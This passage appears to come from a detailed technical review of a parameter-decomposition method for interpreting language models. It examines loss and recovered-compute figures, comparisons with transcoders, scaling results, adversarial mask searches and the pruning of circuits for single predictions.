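| All, each with a mask equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row concerns parameter faithfulness. Removing the remainders while keeping every subcomponent raises the loss by only 0.01, so the subcomponents account for nearly everything that the decomposed matrices do on this text. A remainder could matter more in other combinations, because this test removes all the remainders together and keeps every subcomponent.

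The other rows concern minimality and mechanistic faithfulness. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the average probability of the correct next token (a geometric mean) from about 6.6% to about 5.3%. If the decomposition met both criteria perfectly, every permitted mask would give the same output and the loss would not change.

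Nearly all of this rise comes from subcomponents that VPD rates as completely removable. A typical position has almost 9,800 of them, and removing them all adds 0.22 to the loss. Random masks leave them at half strength on average and give a loss about halfway between the two extremes. We would expect this pattern if many unneeded subcomponents each made a small, mostly helpful contribution, although the averages can't rule out a few with large effects.

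The method leaves some gap because training balances output errors against the penalty on importance. A weaker penalty should bring the loss closer to 2.71 and make more subcomponents count as needed, so the figures of 205 subcomponents and a loss of 2.94 reflect one of many possible compromises. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future predictor could give a range of cut-offs, so that the same decomposition would provide both a short, rough account of the model and a longer, more accurate one.

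Dropping all subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 or less adds only 0.01 to the loss. Raising the threshold to 0.5 adds another 0.07.

Information about the next token could in principle also leak into the measurements, because VPD's predictor has access to that token when it chooses masks. Training creates little pressure for this, since it rewards matching the original model's predictions and not guessing the next token. Restricting the predictor to earlier text would rule out the leak.

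### What recovered compute measures

The last column of the table shows each loss as a share of the original model's training. Bushnaq and colleagues find the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the masked one, then divide the computation used up to that point by the total. A score of 11.8% means that the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training.

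The measure makes small differences in loss look large because language models improve quickly at first and slowly later. This model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, and the other 92% lowered it by only 0.31. Near the end of the curve, a rise of 0.01 means losing 17.6% of the compute. The measure therefore helps guard against dismissing a small rise in loss, since late improvements may include abilities that took a long time to learn. But the percentages also depend on how long the developers trained the model, and a longer final stretch with little improvement would lower them all.

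The 11.8% figure also doesn't show which predictions changed. A model early in training and a masked version of the finished model can have the same average loss but make different mistakes, so the needed subcomponents don't necessarily contain 11.8% of what the model learned.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier study that replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million units. The reconstruction recovered 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while VPD recovered between 8% and 27% with all of its matrices masked. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency. The models also differ enormously in size, so the comparison is weak evidence that either method is better.

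### Against transcoders on the same model

Comparing different methods on the same network is fairer. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on the four-layer model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and recorded how much the cross-entropy rose.

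The number of active parts depends on what counts as a part. A VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and an MLP has two, while one cross-layer unit can act in several layers. The comparison therefore used three measures: active parts per module, active parts involved in reconstructing one MLP's output, and total parameters in the active parts. VPD had a smaller rise in loss at a given count under all three.

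However, the training objectives favoured VPD. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, which is closely related to what the comparison measures, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's general advantage disappeared.

The new results depended on each transcoder's input. In one arrangement, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In another, each receives activations that contain the errors of the transcoders before it. A third arrangement replaces only one MLP at a time.

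| Method | Rise in loss in the arrangement used for training | Rise in loss in another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5, when errors pass from layer to layer |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2, on original activations |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |
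| VPD | Not trained for one arrangement | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the arrangement they were trained for, but most did very badly in other arrangements. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with the errors of earlier transcoders present learns to correct those errors as well as to imitate its own MLP. This lowers the final loss but makes the transcoder a worse description of the original layer.

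They attribute VPD's stability to training with many different masks and to its subcomponents, which sum to the original weights and use the original nonlinear functions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of all three arrangements might also become stable, which would mean that VPD's stability comes mostly from the varied training and little from its subcomponents summing to the original weights.

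In the earlier table, keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss by 0.23 when VPD masked all 24 matrices. Here it raised the loss by at least 0.32, even though VPD masked only the MLPs. These figures are hard to reconcile. The two evaluations may have differed in some other way, so it is safer not to combine their results.

### Splitting and merging

The argument that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting had rested on small networks with known parts. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on the language model by running VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents became active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. By contrast, when transcoder dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 units, the number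 of units in use grew almost in proportion.

This is the best evidence so far that VPD does not keep dividing a network more finely when given more capacity. It rules out the possibility that VPD keeps the number of needed subcomponents down to 205 only by using an ever larger dictionary of narrow special cases. The result comes from a single language model, although Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed.

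A second check is less convincing than it looks. It counts a part of a small decomposition and a part of a large one as a match if their output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that the large transcoder had split them. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

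But VPD's subcomponents often fail to match even between runs that differ only in their random starting point. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in another, the average similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on the same kind of test. If many subcomponents have no match above 0.5, few can have two, whether or not VPD splits anything. The flat count of active subcomponents avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on matching.

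The low agreement also affects how we interpret the number 205, because two runs can need similar numbers of subcomponents and achieve similar losses while dividing the weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally good decompositions rather than one correct answer.

Merging separate mechanisms into one subcomponent would distort the count in the opposite direction, because the 205 needed subcomponents could then contain more than 205 mechanisms. Even with the penalty on frequent use, the VPD team told the language model that labelled the subcomponents to watch for any with two roles, one for each sign of the activation. It labelled one subcomponent in the second layer as responding positively to function words, such as "the" and "of", and negatively to content words. That may well be a single computation that distinguishes the two kinds of word. Bushnaq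 and colleagues don't report how often a subcomponent combines separate mechanisms.

### Whether transformers are sparse enough

When the VPD team announced the method online, a reader asked whether it depends on each component mattering at only a small share of token positions. If so, the reader thought, it might miss what people most want to understand, because the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens. For example, a circuit that helps a model write a deceptive character might be active on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, but it would be active far more often if further training made it drive the model's own deception. The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse, but allowed that small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they describe has sparse explanations too.

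One of the developers replied that VPD can find components that matter almost everywhere. In the second attention layer, it found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues report that these were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

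The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used at every position. In theory, VPD should be able to separate circuits that are sometimes used without each other, since doing so lowers the training loss, but the developer was unsure how well this would work in practice for two circuits that are both active very often.

A simple calculation supports both parts of the reply. Suppose one matrix contains two rank-one circuits, each needed independently at a fraction $q$ of positions. If VPD separates them correctly, it needs an average of $2q$ subcomponents per position. If it instead finds two mixtures of the circuits, it needs both mixtures whenever either circuit is in use, for an average of $2(2q-q^2)$ subcomponents per position.

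| Share of positions that need each circuit | Correct split | Two mixtures | Saving from the correct split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |

When the circuits are active 100% of the time, minimality gives no reason to prefer one split over another. Just below 100%, the correct split is still the best, but by so little that errors in the predicted importances could easily hide the advantage. The previous-token subcomponents show that VPD can represent a circuit that is nearly always active. They don't settle the question, because VPD had to find only one such pair, and the objection concerns many such circuits in the same place.

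Some of the loss when VPD keeps only 205 subcomponents could come from computation that is spread thinly over nearly every position. It could equally come from sparse mechanisms that VPD found but rated too low.

### Larger models

The VPD team said at the launch that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Weights Read and Write Features* after applying VPD to one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B has about 120 times as many weights as the four-layer model.

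They measured interpretability by intruder detection. A language model sees four passages on which a component is active and one on which a different component is active, and must pick out the odd one. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues had used a version of this test on their own model and found that VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders when they ignored importances below 0.1. The results on larger models were much worse.

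| Model | VPD | VPD, counting only importances above 0.1 | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 22% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 26% | 57% |

The last column shows results for Cao and colleagues' own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It learns a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the rank-one weight components, and pairs each component with one dictionary entry that switches it on exactly when the entry is active. Training requires the active components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the learning signal doesn't have to travel back from the end of a deep model. Adding a similar loss to VPD helped a little but left it close to chance on Qwen-3-8B.

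Cao and colleagues also deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature and checked whether the change was limited to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as targeted as random deletions, while VPD's were slightly less targeted than random ones.

These results are important because they come from outside the VPD team, but Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method. They used the same VPD loss coefficients for all three models and found that the importance penalty was often too weak or too strong. Correcting the penalty automatically made little difference to the scores. They also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed every layer together. It is therefore unclear whether VPD fails on large models in general or needs settings that nobody has yet found.

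ASPD achieves its scores partly by giving up two of the criteria. It has no penalty that makes the components sum to the original weights, and it doesn't test whether unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues added each of these losses to a transcoder they had rewritten as weight components. On Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder's intruder score fell from 60% to 36% with the penalty on the sum and to 22% with the removal tests. Taking the losses out of VPD had mixed effects.

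This doesn't show that the criteria are mistaken, because intruder detection measures only whether the passages that activate a component are similar. The earlier split of an identity matrix into five enlarged pieces would do very well on this test, since each piece is active on only one kind of input. Yet the pieces sum to far more than the original matrix, and a loss that checks only the active components' output can't detect this.

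Cao and colleagues accept that removal tests may be valuable for editing and for preventing feature splitting, but they are unsure whether a large model can be divided into parts that pass them. So far, the most interpretable decompositions of models with billions of weights are those that don't require the components to add up to the model's weights.

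## Whether unneeded components can be removed in any combination

Mechanistic faithfulness requires that removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need preserves the model's output. The cross-entropy figures for the four-layer model cover only a few simple masks, such as one that removes all the unneeded subcomponents at once. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for masks that change the output as much as possible while adjusting only the subcomponents that are removable according to the decomposition.

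### Searching for the worst masks

The test used 128 texts of 512 tokens each, or 65,536 positions. As in training, the search adjusts the number $r$ in each mask $g+(1-g)r$, where $g$ is the causal importance. Here it uses a single $r$ for each subcomponent and each remainder across the whole batch, for a total of 38,936 numbers.

The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the next token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the masked model's probability, the divergence is

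$$D(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the two models make the same predictions. Otherwise, the masked model typically gives the tokens that the original model predicts a probability lower than the original model does, by a factor of $e^D$.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
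| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

For comparison, random masks on random selections of matrices gave a divergence of about 0.24. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that the masked model's text still made some sense after 20 steps of the search.

After 160 steps, little can be left of the original predictions. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$. The masked model's average divergence is more than twice this bound, so at many positions it must be putting nearly all its probability on tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability.

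The condition therefore fails under a strong search. Removing some combinations of parts destroys the model's predictions, even though every part removed is rated as unneeded in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and say the decomposition is less robust than they would like. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, written for a wider audience, says the search helps ensure that subcomponents labelled unimportant are "truly irrelevant", but doesn't mention what happened when the search ran for longer.

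The true worst case may be worse, because a search can only show that masks at least this harmful exist. Bushnaq and colleagues call their optimiser relatively primitive and expect that a better one is possible. They also advise making each step smaller as the number of steps grows, so that the search can tune the masks more precisely, and they expect deeper models to need more steps. The strength of a result such as "robust to 20 steps" therefore depends on the optimiser, the step size and probably the model's depth.

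### Whether noise could explain the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, because a search that tunes its masks to one input could exploit the harmless noise of inactive circuits. In the earlier example with 10,000 unneeded subcomponents, such a search changes the output by 50, even though the decomposition could still describe the network well.

This is a sound argument against tuning masks to single inputs, but the test above already prevents that by using the same $r$ for all 128 texts. We can estimate how much protection this gives. Suppose that $n$ unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, with random and independent signs at each of $M$ positions. A standard bound on the singular values of random matrices implies that, for any one choice of masks, the root mean square change over all positions is at most about

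$$0.01\,\sqrt n\,\Bigl(1+\sqrt{n/M}\Bigr).$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $M=65{,}536$, the limit is about 1.4. Removing all the subcomponents would change the output by about 1, so the search can gain very little. If positions within a text are so alike that only the 128 texts count as independent, the limit rises to about 10, which is still far below 50.

Independent noise is therefore a poor explanation for a divergence of 25 or 40. Real interference may be less independent, with many subcomponents each having a small effect in the same direction on most texts. Damage may also grow from layer to layer, since later layers would receive activations unlike any in training, and this could explain why the divergence rises so steeply between 80 and 160 steps. But neither effect is the harmless noise described in the argument. Damage this large across 128 texts looks more like the systematic defects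 that Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to penalise.

The divergence could still vary widely between texts in the batch. If the masks had no effect on half of the positions, the divergence on the others would have to average about 80 to give the overall average of 40.2. It would help to measure the divergence on each text and to test whether masks found on one batch also ruin the predictions on another. If they did, the failure could not be caused by tuning the masks to particular texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use the same values of $r$ for the whole dataset, but that this would take too much computation during training.

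### How much robustness is enough

Robustness matters because it lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start by explaining individual predictions, merge those explanations into accounts of narrow abilities such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and continue until they have explained the entire model. Each merged explanation includes subcomponents that a given input doesn't need, so those subcomponents must not change the model's output on that input.

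They say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness is needed. They have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest considering which subcomponents researchers might realistically remove, and on which data. A decomposition would be robust enough if those removals were unlikely to be among the harmful ones. Even a harmful removal might matter little if it affected only a few inputs.

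That is a reasonable standard for an engineer with a particular edit in mind, but it gives no threshold for deciding whether a decomposition has found a network's mechanisms. The same decomposition could pass for one purpose and fail for another, and without a list of intended removals we can't say whether a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps passes.

Under the practical standard, the search for harmful masks matters only because real removals have structure. If researchers' choices had no tendency towards harmful removals, random masks would be a fair test, and the decomposition does much better on those. But someone who erases a model's knowledge of biology removes many related subcomponents at once, and their small effects on other texts may add up instead of cancelling. Researchers also often choose masks with an optimiser, which can find unusual combinations just as the harmful search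 does, so the decomposition should withstand a search at least as strong as theirs.

It seems possible to measure how many explanations can be merged before the error exceeds a chosen limit, because the relevant masks are known. One could keep the subcomponents needed at one position in a text, add those needed at two other positions, then at ten, then at a thousand, and record how the output at the first position changes. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar proposal, that future searches could concentrate on masks built from the subcomponents that other inputs in the batch need.

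The existing measurements don't predict how such a test would turn out. Keeping only the subcomponents that a position needs raises the cross-entropy moderately, and keeping all subcomponents hardly raises it. Every merged explanation lies between these two masks, but so do many of the combinations the search can try, and some of those raise the cross-entropy far more than either mask does.

### Testing pieces that belong together

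Part of the damage may come from breaking up components that should stay whole, since VPD masks their subcomponents separately. Suppose that a component consists of two subcomponents with masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, and that together they shift an output by

$$3m_1-3m_2.$$

If we remove the component as a single unit, fully or partly, its two subcomponents have equal masks and the output never changes. Masking the subcomponents separately can shift the output by as much as 3, so VPD has to rate both as needed, even though the component they form is unneeded.

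The masks for one component form a line, while separate masks for its two subcomponents fill a square, and masks for ten subcomponents fill a ten-dimensional cube. The search for harmful masks can use the whole cube. If the subcomponents pass the test, any grouping of them into components is guaranteed to pass too. The components may still pass when the subcomponents fail, because every harmful mask might depend on separating subcomponents that belong together.

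Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this makes much difference in practice. One way to find out would be to group the subcomponents and repeat the search with one value of $r$ per group, but the result would depend on the grouping, and they did not tune their grouping procedure carefully. Larger groups also make the test easier to pass. If every subcomponent were in one group, the search could only strengthen or weaken all the unneeded ones together. The grouping would therefore need to be justified by something other than the test, such as the description length that the procedure already uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn the groups during training and mask each group as a unit.

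### Training with and without harmful masks

To test the effect of the harmful masks, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of the same model without them, keeping everything else the same. They report that the masks greatly improved the decomposition at small values of $r$, where the unneeded subcomponents are almost entirely removed.

Random masks prepare a decomposition badly for this simple removal because the unneeded subcomponents are almost never all weak at once during training. At each position, VPD applies random masks to a random selection of the 24 matrices and leaves the others whole. Within the selected matrices, every unneeded subcomponent gets its own $r$, and the average of many such draws is close to one half. The unneeded subcomponents therefore nearly always keep at least about half their total strength, and usually well over half. A search, unlike random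 sampling, can push all the values down together.

Researchers remove nearly all the unneeded subcomponents when they test whether the needed ones are sufficient, so this result is useful because it doesn't depend on unusual combinations of masks. But the result comes from a single pair of runs on one model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that decompositions trained without harmful masks could be made to do worse than uniform guessing. But their main decomposition, which they trained with the search for such masks, also does worse than uniform guessing after 160 steps, so this training has not eliminated the problem.

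The search used in training may be too weak. At the end of training, it reached a divergence of 0.57, while a fresh search on evaluation data reached 0.93. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the training search masks only a random selection of matrices and has separate values of $r$ for each text in the batch. Still, VPD makes only three updates to its harmful masks for each batch, and training does little to make a decomposition robust to masks that the search never finds.

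Training can greatly improve some of the simpler scores without improving the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding a reward for good output when the masks equal the importances soon makes that output almost identical to the original. They leave this reward out because it can increase without the decomposition capturing any more of the model's computation.

### Pruning to a single prediction

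The choice of masks also affects which parts researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The decomposition rates hundreds of subcomponents as needed for this sentence, but many serve other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore pruned the set to find the subcomponents that matter for "her".

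Pruning leaves the subcomponents unchanged and learns new importances for this one sentence, starting from those that VPD's predictor supplies. A subcomponent that the predictor rated at 0 cannot return. If $\tilde g$ stands for the new importances, the procedure minimises

$$-\ln p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her})+\lambda\sum|\tilde g|^{p},$$

where the sum covers every eligible subcomponent at every position and λ sets the pressure to keep few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues used $p=0.3$ and 2,000 steps of optimisation. They compared three kinds of masks during pruning: masks equal to the importances, random masks, and an equal mixture of random and harmful masks.

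With only one sentence, the search for harmful masks can't share mask values across many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues let the search adjust masks only for subcomponents that the predictor rated above 0 on this sentence, and they give the rest random masks. This keeps the search from exploiting noise in the thousands of inactive subcomponents. The search takes four steps, both during pruning and in the final test.

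| Masks used during pruning | Subcomponents kept | "Her" with masks equal to importances | "Her" with random masks | "Her" with harmful masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and harmful | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six, the model also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". A corresponding set of six for "The prince lost his crown" makes the model predict "his" even in the sentence about the princess.

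These six subcomponents are clearly not arbitrary, since they match the strongest pathways in the set of 150 almost exactly. However, they don't include the parts that suppress competing predictions. Little competes with "her" when the other subcomponents are all absent or randomly masked, but a harmful mask can keep the subcomponents that favour other words and remove those that normally counteract them.

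The gap between 6 and 150 is hard to interpret because the penalty λ was 1 in the run that kept six subcomponents and 0.09 in the run that kept 150, while the total weight on predicting "her" was the same. The first run was therefore under about eleven times as much pressure to discard subcomponents, which may explain some of the difference in size.

Sets pruned without harmful masks often predict the right word more confidently than the original model does, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as further evidence against such sets. The six subcomponents here give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. But the 150 subcomponents give it a probability of 1.000 under the same kind of mask. Both results follow from an objective that rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative that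 compares all the output probabilities at that position, which would be a better way to judge whether a pruned set reproduces the model.

Even the larger set is incomplete, because harmful masks lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. For the sentence about the prince, the corresponding set has 160 subcomponents, and harmful masks lower the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383. The two large sets share 95 subcomponents at the same positions. The search took only four steps, and a longer one might well find more missing subcomponents.

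### A check against the original model

A second example gives better evidence because it includes a comparison with the original model, which gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Pruning with harmful masks kept 158 subcomponents, while pruning with masks equal to the importances kept 14. Those 14 failed completely under harmful masks.

The set of 158 includes five subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at "v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed these five from the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the five from the pruned set. With harmful masks on the rest, the probability was 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. With masks equal to the importances, it stayed at about 1.000, as if the second attention layer played no part in the prediction.

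The simpler masks therefore led to the wrong result for a part that the model relies on. This conclusion doesn't assume that harmful masks are the right test, because the correct result comes from the original model. However, the close match between 0.021 and 0.015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harmful masks tend to lower the probability anyway and might produce a low number after almost any removal.

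A removal that barely affects the original model would be a useful control. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that removing all but one of the pruned set's attention outputs in the last layer lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. If the pruned set also changed little under harmful masks after this removal, we would have better reason to trust that the masks distinguish important parts from unimportant ones.

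That removal left out one output, and removing that output essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because it helps set the usual size of the activations, not because it does any sophisticated computation. A removal test can therefore show that the model needs a part without showing that the part has anything to do with brackets.

### What follows for other circuits

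Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem probably affects much of the research on circuits. Some methods learn a mask over a network's weights and then remove weights using only that mask. They never test what happens when the discarded weights are partly present, or present in some other combination. Bushnaq and colleagues think the resulting subnetworks are very unlikely to withstand harmful masks.

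The pruning results make this plausible, but they come from a few short prompts on one small model, with the team's own subcomponents. Pruning for one prediction in one sentence also leaves unusual freedom to find a shortcut. The earlier methods learn a mask for a whole set of inputs, so a shortcut would have to work on all of them. Running the harmful search on published subnetworks could show whether this is enough to prevent the problem.

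Circuit researchers have also asked for more than good output from the circuit alone. In their study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit to be complete as well as faithful, meaning that removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. The bracket experiment is a test of this kind. With masks equal to the importances, the pruned set fails badly, even without a search for harmful masks. Completeness tests could therefore catch some of the same errors, provided researchers try the right removals.

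Bushnaq and colleagues see another advantage in masking weights, which is that researchers don't have to choose a replacement for what they remove. When researchers remove a neuron or an attention head, they must replace its activation with something, such as zero, its average value or its value on another input. Masking weights still involves a choice of baseline, however, because it treats zero weights as the natural form of absence. The search for harmful masks covers every strength between zero and the full component, but it doesn't test how the model would behave if something else took the component's place.

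How serious the problem is depends on what the circuit is used for. The six subcomponents for "her" show one way the model can produce the word, and they also work on a sentence about a lady, which is evidence that the route is real. Predicting what the model will do after an edit also requires the parts that suppress other answers, which make up much of what the weaker tests discard.
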